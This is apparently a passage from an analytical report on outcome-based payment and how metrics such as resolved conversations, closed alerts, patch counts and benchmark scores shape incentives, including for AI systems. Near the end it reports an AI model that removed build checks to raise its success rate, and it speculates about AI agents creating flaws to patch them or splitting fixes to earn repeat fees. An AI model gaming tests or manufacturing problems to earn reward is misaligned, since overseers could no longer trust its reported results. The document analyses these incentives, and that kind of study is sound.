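A payer who stops counting repairs has to observe something harder to measure. HFC-23 emissions are an example. Countries now have to report them under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-depleting substances, and in 2024 they reported 1,003 tonnes from the production of HCFC-22 and related chemicals. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) puts the total, including other known sources, at between 1,500 and 3,500 tonnes, but atmospheric measurements imply about 14,000. The Panel can't explain the gap, which is much larger than the uncertainty in the measurements. Governments that paid for low reported emissions could therefore be paying while the gas was still escaping.

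Measuring results also takes time. The Peterborough bond began in 2010, and investors learned in July 2017 that they would be repaid in full. Webster (2017) notes that the government published the final results about a year late. By then a national reform had extended supervision to short-sentence prisoners everywhere, which ended the comparison after the second group. A small charity could not have waited years for its income, so it needed investors to fund the work, and the government had to pay them a return for taking that risk.

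Payment for luck is less of a problem when the harm is common. Suppose 2,000 released prisoners would average 1.5 reconvictions each, with a standard deviation of 2.1, and the comparison group is accurate. A service with no effect would then reach the target of a 7.5% reduction by chance less than once in 100 tries. With only 100 prisoners, it would reach it about 30% of the time. Even with 2,000 prisoners, a service that truly cut reconvictions by 9% would miss the target through bad luck about one time in three. Engine suppliers' income also depends on luck, because it falls when airlines fly less, however reliable the engines are.

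Paying for results can also make easy cases more attractive. A dentist on capitation earns more from a patient with good teeth than from one who needs six fillings, unless the payment is higher for patients with greater needs. A forest developer does best with land that is remote enough to be safe but is forecast to be under threat. The Peterborough contract avoided this problem because the prison, not the service, determined who was in the group.

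Inflating the baseline can be more profitable than inflating the results, because one false figure may affect many years of payments. The CDM's HFC-23 programme became public in 2003, but its limits depended on production up to the end of 2004. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence that factories increased their output or waste ratios during that period. At a waste ratio of 3%, a factory that raised its highest annual output of HCFC-22 from 10,000 to 11,000 tonnes could earn up to 351,000 extra credits a year over a seven-year crediting period. The board could have prevented this by using only data from before the announcement.

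### Why two of the contracts worked

The engine contracts and the Peterborough bond had several advantages over the others. Failures and reconvictions were common enough for a few years of data to be informative, whereas a clean record proves almost nothing when accidents are rare. Airlines already record flying hours, and courts already record convictions, so the payer did not have to rely on figures from the supplier or the service. The supplier and the service could also address the causes of failure, by maintaining engines earlier or by helping men find somewhere to live.

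They could also bear the risk. A large engine manufacturer can spread the cost of a breakdown over thousands of engines. The bond passed the risk of failure from the charity to investors who had chosen to take it. An independent garage that offered hourly contracts on three lorries might go bankrupt after one bad month.

The dental pilot lacked the first advantage in practice, because decay often takes longer to develop than the pilot lasted, and nobody based payment on an independent check of patients' teeth. Anyone could check the satellite images used for the forest credits, but the seller forecast the baseline. The contrast with Peterborough suggests that when payment is based on a difference, who sets the baseline and when matters more than how well the payer measures the outcome. A comparison group observed afterwards is harder to inflate than a prediction, but it leaves both sides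 unsure for years about what they will pay or receive.

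## Evidence from metrics applied to AI systems

Some companies that sell AI systems now charge only when their software gets a result, under contracts much like those for aircraft engines. In customer service, the result is usually a resolved conversation. This is an event-based score, because the seller earns nothing until a customer has a problem. Security teams use similar scores when they count the alerts an AI system closes or the software flaws it patches, and so do coding benchmarks that count repaired bugs. It is fairly easy to work out what these scores reward, but there is much less evidence of how they change behaviour.

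### Support agents paid by the resolution

An AI support agent answers customers by chat, email or phone, and hands over to human staff when it can't help. Fin, from the company formerly called Intercom, costs $0.99 per "outcome", which usually means a resolved conversation. In April 2026 HubSpot switched from charging $1.00 per conversation to $0.50 per resolved conversation. In July Salesforce introduced a support agent priced at $2 per resolution. Zendesk charges about $1.50 to buyers who commit to a volume in advance and $2 to those who don't, according to The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice*.

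*Outcome-Based Pricing Models* (Mitchell, 2026) cites an HFS Research finding that 76% of customer-service buyers at large companies are open to outcome-based pricing, but only 5% had such a contract in July 2026.

Suppose an online shop has 20,000 support conversations a month, 5,000 of them about a discount code that fails at checkout. These are easy for the agent, which resolves 4,500 of them. The table shows what happens when the shop fixes the code.

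| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Resolved by the AI agent | 14,000 | 9,500 |
| Left for human staff | 6,000 | 5,500 |
| Resolution rate | 70% | 63% |
| Seller's income at $0.99 | $13,860 | $9,405 |

The seller loses about a third of its income. Its resolution rate also falls, because the conversations that disappeared were mostly easy. Sellers advertise this rate prominently. When Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase of Fin in September, it announced that Fin resolved 76% of conversations on average. A buyer who compares sellers on resolution rate may prefer a seller whose customers have many simple, preventable problems.

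The seller can't usually create such problems, because the shop controls its own checkout. The shop also has a good reason to fix the code, since the repair would save it $4,455 in fees and the cost of 500 conversations with staff. But the shop first has to find out that so many customers have the same complaint. The seller's software reads all the complaints, so the seller is well placed to tell the shop, but it would lose money by doing so.

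Sellers may tell their customers anyway, because prevention helps sell the software. A Forrester study estimates that a composite company using Zendesk's analytics to improve its products and help pages reduces contacts per order by 25% and saves $10.3 million over three years. Forrester lists this benefit separately from the 30% of inquiries that the AI agents resolve.

No study seems to have measured whether payment per resolution changes the number of tickets. Sellers paid this way earn less when there are fewer tickets to resolve, but it is only a prediction that they will neglect prevention as a result. HubSpot's price change could provide some evidence, since more than 8,000 customers had activated its agent. Researchers could compare how often people contacted these companies before and after April 2026, although they would need similar companies with unchanged contracts to rule out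 other causes.

### When silence counts as a resolution

Few customers report back when a support agent has solved their problem, so sellers have to decide how to count those who stop replying. They generally treat silence as success, but differ in how long they wait and what else they check.

| Support agent | When silence becomes a resolution |
|---|---|
| Fin | 24 hours after the agent's last answer |
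| HubSpot | 72 hours after the customer's last message, if the agent has shared a source or taken an action |
| Zendesk | 72 hours after the last activity, if an AI check finds the agent's reply relevant |
| Salesforce | 2 hours in a messaging session or 10 minutes in a voice session, after more than two turns |

Salesforce's announcement promises no charge if a customer "walks away unhappy", but in practice Salesforce waives the charge only if the customer gives negative feedback or asks for a human. Martin, in *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*, asked the company whether it would charge for a customer who closed the tab and went to a competitor. Prasad Raje, the executive in charge of the product, replied that "we have no visibility into why" a customer leaves. Fin's stated policy is to bill for a frustrated customer who leaves after an answer, but not if the agent detects the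 frustration and hands over to a person.

Some rules can count even less helpful replies as resolutions. Zendesk sends automatic replies to certain tickets and counts a resolution if neither the customer nor a human agent posts a public reply within 72 hours. A useless automatic reply could therefore count as a resolution if the support team took four days to answer. In a comment on an older version of the pricing, one Zendesk customer complained that the software counted a message saying the office was closed. This is a single anecdote, but it is a documented complaint rather than a prediction.

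An AI check may catch some of these cases. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* sets a stricter test than Zendesk's, because a language model must judge that the agent resolved the conversation, not only that its reply was relevant. But a transcript may not show clearly whether the customer was satisfied.

In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) used a language model to estimate customers' satisfaction in 70,450 support conversations from an online fundraising platform. Customers had rated 3,911 of the conversations from 1 to 5. The model flagged only 31% of those rated 3 or lower as unsatisfactory, and about half of the conversations it flagged had higher ratings. One customer asked for a refund of a duplicate donation and complained of "a definite run around". The model predicted a satisfaction score of 4, but the customer gave a 1.

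Potteiger's model was not one of the sellers' billing checks, and those checks may be more accurate. The ratings cover under 6% of conversations, and people who give up may be less likely to leave a rating. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that an AI check can reliably distinguish satisfied customers from those who have given up.

A buyer can get better evidence by checking which customers come back. Osmundsen (2026), in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, asked Fin for a report on customers who open a new conversation within a chosen period after a supposed resolution. Fin marked the request as released in June. According to Mitchell, many contact centres consider a case resolved only if the customer doesn't call back within 30 days, ten times as long as the longest wait in the table. Even a 30-day rule misses customers who go to a competitor. To find them, a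 buyer could phone a random sample of customers who stopped replying, though some would not answer.

Poor answers can also earn the seller a second fee. Fin cancels its charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period. But it bills by the conversation, so a customer who starts a new one can trigger another charge. HubSpot finalizes a conversation's status after 72 hours, and later negative feedback doesn't change it. If the customer replies to an email thread after that and the agent delivers another resolution, HubSpot charges again. An agent that solved half a problem this week and half the next could therefore earn its seller twice as much as one that solved it all at once. This gives sellers an incentive to manufacture harm, but there is no public evidence that any seller has designed an agent to do so.

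### The sellers' case against charging per seat

Business software companies have traditionally charged per seat, meaning for each employee who uses the product. This works badly for a seller whose product replaces employees. Stripe, which handles Fin's billing, gives the example of a company with 1,000 customer-service staff that might eventually need only 200. Under seat pricing, the seller would lose 80% of its income from that customer because its AI agent worked well.

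Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* argues that older companies face this conflict, while a seller paid by the resolution benefits from improving its agent. The argument is convincing but incomplete. Sierra adds that its pricing motivates buyers to send it as many customer interactions as possible, and takes this as a sign that both sides have the same interests. Buyers do want the agent to handle more of their existing conversations, but they would also like to have fewer conversations.

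The table compares four ways to charge the online shop, assuming each member of staff handles 500 conversations a month. The first column of figures shows how the seller's monthly income changes if the shop repairs the discount code. The second shows the change if the shop leaves the code alone and the seller improves the agent so that it resolves 2,000 more conversations.

| Price | Shop repairs the code | Seller improves the agent |
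|---|---|---|
| $0.99 per resolution | −$4,455 | +$1,980 |
| $1 per conversation | −$5,000 | 0 |
| $100 per seat | −$100 | −$400 |
| Flat monthly fee | 0 | 0 |

Only payment per resolution rewards the seller for a better agent, which supports the sellers' case. But none of the four prices rewards the seller for helping to prevent the problem, and prevention costs the seller far more under payment per resolution than under payment per seat.

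Payment per conversation is no better in this respect, although it avoids arguments about what counts as resolved. Jiang (2024), in *Pricing the AI Agent Economy*, gives the absence of such arguments as a reason most customers of Decagon, another seller of support agents, prefer to pay per conversation. A flat fee neither rewards nor penalizes prevention. However, *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), which applies contract theory to AI, warns that a subscription can lead sellers to accept lower quality to save costs.

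The amount of the fee matters as well as what it pays for. HubSpot's agent resolves 65% of conversations, so switching to a fee of about $0.50 per resolution cut the company's average income per conversation from $1.00 to about $0.33. HubSpot now loses about a third as much income when a customer doesn't need to write in.

### Counting contacts instead of resolutions

To reward prevention, a shop could track its contact rate, the number of contacts per customer or per order. Contacts are events, but the shop wants fewer of them, so the rate serves as a proxy for a state in which customers have no problems. If the shop in the example has 100,000 customers, repairing the discount code lowers the rate from 20 to 15 contacts per 100 customers. Decagon's *What is contact rate* notes that a sudden rise is often the first visible sign of a product bug.

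The contact rate can stay the same while an AI agent takes over most of the work. Fini's *Contact rate*, from another seller, explains that automation changes who handles a problem before anyone fixes its cause. It recommends publishing both total contacts and the number that reach human staff. For the online shop, the repair lowers total contacts from 20 to 15 per 100 customers, but contacts that reach staff fall only from 6 to 5.5. A manager who tracked only the staff's workload would see little benefit from the repair.

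Most of the conversations Potteiger studied seem to have had a cause that someone could have addressed. The model classified 43,704 of them (62%) as ones in which the customer was satisfied but had reported a specific problem. These would count as successes in a tally of resolutions, but as problems to reduce under the contact rate. The 62% figure probably overstates how much a company could prevent, because the "problems" included questions such as where to find a QR code. The data also come from a single company, and Potteiger works for a firm that sells this kind of analysis.

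The contact rate would be a risky basis for payment. A shop can lower it by hiding the link to customer service, which prevents complaints but not the problems behind them. Customers may also stop writing because they no longer expect help. A postal strike can double the rate even when neither the shop nor the seller has done anything wrong. A flat fee with a small bonus for a lower contact rate would weaken these incentives, especially if the shop also surveyed customers who had not contacted it.

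### Closed alerts

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for signs of attack. Its software raises an alert when activity such as logins from two countries within an hour matches a detection rule. An analyst then decides whether to act or close the alert as harmless. According to Prophet Security's *AI SOC Statistics*, teams surveyed in 2025 received an average of 960 alerts a day and never investigated about 40% of them. Prophet Security sells AI for this work, so it has an interest in showing that teams are overwhelmed.

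AI agents now do much of the work of investigating security alerts. Google Cloud reports that its triage agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts, and TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* gives the time saved on each. If an analyst would otherwise have spent half an hour on every alert, the agent has saved about 2.4 million hours of work. But if teams would have ignored two alerts in five, the saving is smaller, and part of the benefit is that those alerts were investigated at all.

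The number of alerts depends on how sensitive the rules are. Suppose attackers try to enter a company's network ten times in a month. Strict rules raise 200 alerts and catch six of the attempts, while looser rules raise 5,000 alerts and catch nine. An agent that closes all the alerts under the looser rules appears to do 25 times as much work, although the company detects only three more attacks. The looser rules may well be worth having, but the number of closed alerts doesn't show this.

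A seller that supplies both the detection rules and the agent that investigates alerts could increase the alert count by writing more rules. In Google Cloud's *Agentic defense with Google Security Operations*, one AI agent writes rules to fill gaps in coverage and another investigates the alerts. Nothing suggests that Google writes extra rules to make the second agent look productive. The risk would arise if a buyer paid for each closed alert, and the available figures can't show whether that would change how sellers write rules.

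A fall in closed alerts is equally hard to interpret. If a company gives its staff physical security keys, stolen passwords become much less useful, and alerts about suspicious logins might fall from 300 a month to 20. The same fall could occur because somebody switched off a detection rule or a server stopped sending its logs, which would leave the company more exposed.

Accuracy can also mislead, because real attacks are rare. Of the 5,000 alerts in the example, 4,991 are harmless. An agent that closed every alert without looking would be right 99.8% of the time but miss all nine attacks. A buyer therefore needs to know what share of real attacks the agent recognises, and needs an independent way to find out which alerts were real attacks.

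Speed is a more useful measure, though it has a similar weakness. Prophet Security says alerts wait an average of 56 minutes before anyone examines them. It also cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike, which found that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to others. Examining alerts within a minute could therefore stop attacks that would succeed after an hour's delay. But an agent can also lower its average time by closing difficult alerts without investigating them properly.

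A state-based score would measure how long intruders were inside the network. But the company can only count the intruders it knows about, so a team that detects nobody gets a perfect score. One solution is to stage attacks. If testers carry out 20 attacks without warning and the team stops 15, the company knows both figures. Google's rule-writing agent does something similar on a smaller scale when it tests new rules on synthetic events. Such tests can't cover methods the testers haven't thought of, and a team that learns the testers' habits may do better in tests than against real criminals.

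### Error budgets

Teams that run online services score a state that is easier to observe. Users can either load a page or they can't, and the service records most of their attempts. Many teams therefore set a service-level target, such as being available 99.9% of the time. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, or 43.2 minutes in a 30-day month.

Suppose one team has 40 outages in a month and repairs each in one minute, while another has a single outage that lasts five minutes. The first team is credited with 40 repairs to the second's one, but it has used 40 minutes of its error budget while the second has used only five. The second team, whose users had less downtime, therefore does better on the error budget. The SRE-Marathon results showed a similar gap between credit for handling faults and the service users got.

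An error budget also limits one form of interference, blocking other engineers' changes. New releases cause many outages, so a team with a target of 100% reliability would have a reason to block them all. Under a common arrangement, engineers may keep releasing changes until they have used up the budget, and then have to concentrate on reliability until the budget recovers. The team accepts a small amount of harm so that other people can do their work. The house-cleaning robot had no such allowance, so it gained from locking out the child.

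The budget counts only problems that make the service unavailable. A thief can copy a customer database while every page loads normally, so availability can't replace the security measures. Broken backups also use none of the budget until somebody needs to restore from them.

Where the team measures availability also affects the result. If it counts failed requests on its own servers, it will miss users whose requests never arrive because of a network fault. If it leaves out planned maintenance, it can describe more of its downtime as planned. These ways to cheat are easy to predict from the definitions, but an outsider can check for them fairly easily by testing the service every minute and comparing the results.

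### Patches and undiscovered flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to break into a program or make it misbehave, and a patch is a change that removes it. AI systems can now search for vulnerabilities and write patches. The number of patches they produce is a natural metric for these systems but a poor guide to how safe the software is. Each genuine patch makes the software safer, but the total depends on how many flaws there were to begin with and how hard anyone looked.

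Suppose a program contains 1,000 vulnerabilities. Its engineers used to find 20 a year, and a new AI tool finds 300 in its first month. The company's record now looks 15 times worse than in an ordinary year, although the program is safer. If another company publishes only five patches, an outsider can't tell from the count whether its engineers wrote careful code or nobody there has searched for vulnerabilities.

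Memory-safe programming languages are an example of prevention. In older languages such as C and C++, a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers often exploit such mistakes. Rust and other memory-safe languages rule out most of them before the program runs. Google has written much of Android's new code in Rust, and reported in November 2025 that memory-safety flaws had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20%.

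Memory-safety flaws can fall as a share of all flaws even if their number doesn't. If they stayed at 76 a year while other flaws rose from 24 to 324, their share would drop from 76% to 19%. Google's figures for flaw density, the number of flaws per million lines of code, are therefore more informative. The company estimated a density of about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines for Android's C and C++ code. In roughly 5 million lines of Rust, it had found one potential flaw, which it fixed before release. That is a density of 0.2.

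A rate estimated from one flaw is uncertain. If flaws occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 per million lines. Even the upper end is around 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++, so chance can't explain the difference. A more serious concern is that researchers have had longer to search the older code, but they would have to have missed thousands of flaws in the Rust code for the two rates to be equal.

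A count of patches would have given the Android team almost no credit for moving to Rust. At the earlier density of memory-safety flaws, 5 million lines would eventually have produced about 5,000 to patch, but the team had only one. An AI system rewarded for each patch would likewise get more reward from a program in C than from the same program in Rust, so it would have no incentive to recommend Rust.

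Flaw density has its own weaknesses as a target. A programmer can lower it by writing the same program in more lines. It also covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody counts, which may leave out flaws that Rust doesn't prevent, such as a missing password check. Above all, it counts only flaws that someone has found, so a company could lower it by discouraging people from looking.

Nobody can observe the true number of flaws, but two independent searches give a rough estimate. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws in a program, another finds 50, and 30 of these are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, so it has probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of

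60 × 50 / 30 = 100

The teams have found 80 different flaws between them, so about 20 remain. This estimate will be too low if some flaws are easier for both teams to find. That is likely when both use AI models with similar training, because they would tend to find and miss the same flaws. The heavy overlap in their results would then make it look as if few flaws were left.

Planting known flaws in a copy of the program gives a more reliable measure of how well a search works. If an AI system finds 45 of 50 planted flaws, it probably finds most flaws of that type. It may do worse on real flaws, which weren't designed to be found.

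An AI system that both wrote code and earned a reward for patching it could manufacture harm by adding flaws and then fixing them. This is still a prediction, since nobody seems to have run the direct test suggested earlier.

### Benchmarks that count fixed issues

Coding benchmarks mostly use event-based scores as well. SWE-bench, an influential 2023 example, gives an AI system a real software project and an issue, which is a report of a bug or missing feature. The system changes the code, and the benchmark then runs some tests that failed before the correct change and others that already passed. The system resolves the issue if all of these tests pass, and its score is the percentage of issues it resolves.

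This is a reasonable way to test whether a system can repair software. Each task starts from a fixed copy of the project with the issue already in it, so the system can't raise its score by creating more issues or by preventing them. The benchmark discards the project once the tests have run, so a repair that makes later changes harder scores the same as a clean one.

A maintenance benchmark addresses this by keeping the same codebase through a series of changes, so that earlier changes affect later ones. In an invented example, a hasty system succeeds at 90% of first changes, but each change it makes lowers its chance of success on later ones by 5 percentage points. A careful system succeeds at 80% of changes, and its changes don't make later ones harder. The hasty system scores higher on single issues, but over ten changes to one codebase it averages 67.5%, while the careful system stays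 at 80%.

The maintenance score is closer to a state-based one because it depends on the condition in which each change leaves the code. However, it measures that condition only through the changes the benchmark's designers chose. Code that is easy to extend with new payment methods may be very hard to translate into other languages, and the score will not reflect this unless one of the changes requires a translation. Longer series of changes also cost more to run. An early mistake can affect every later result, so designers need many codebases to tell a poor system from an unlucky one.

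Both kinds of benchmark rely on tests, which a system can pass without doing the work. The LinkedIn model described earlier raised its success rate at repairing builds by removing the code that checked them. A maintenance benchmark would be open to the same trick if the system could edit the tests. Designers can block such edits and add new tests at each stage to expose damage from earlier changes. Problems that no test covers, such as a slow memory leak, would still go unrecorded until a later change happened to expose them.
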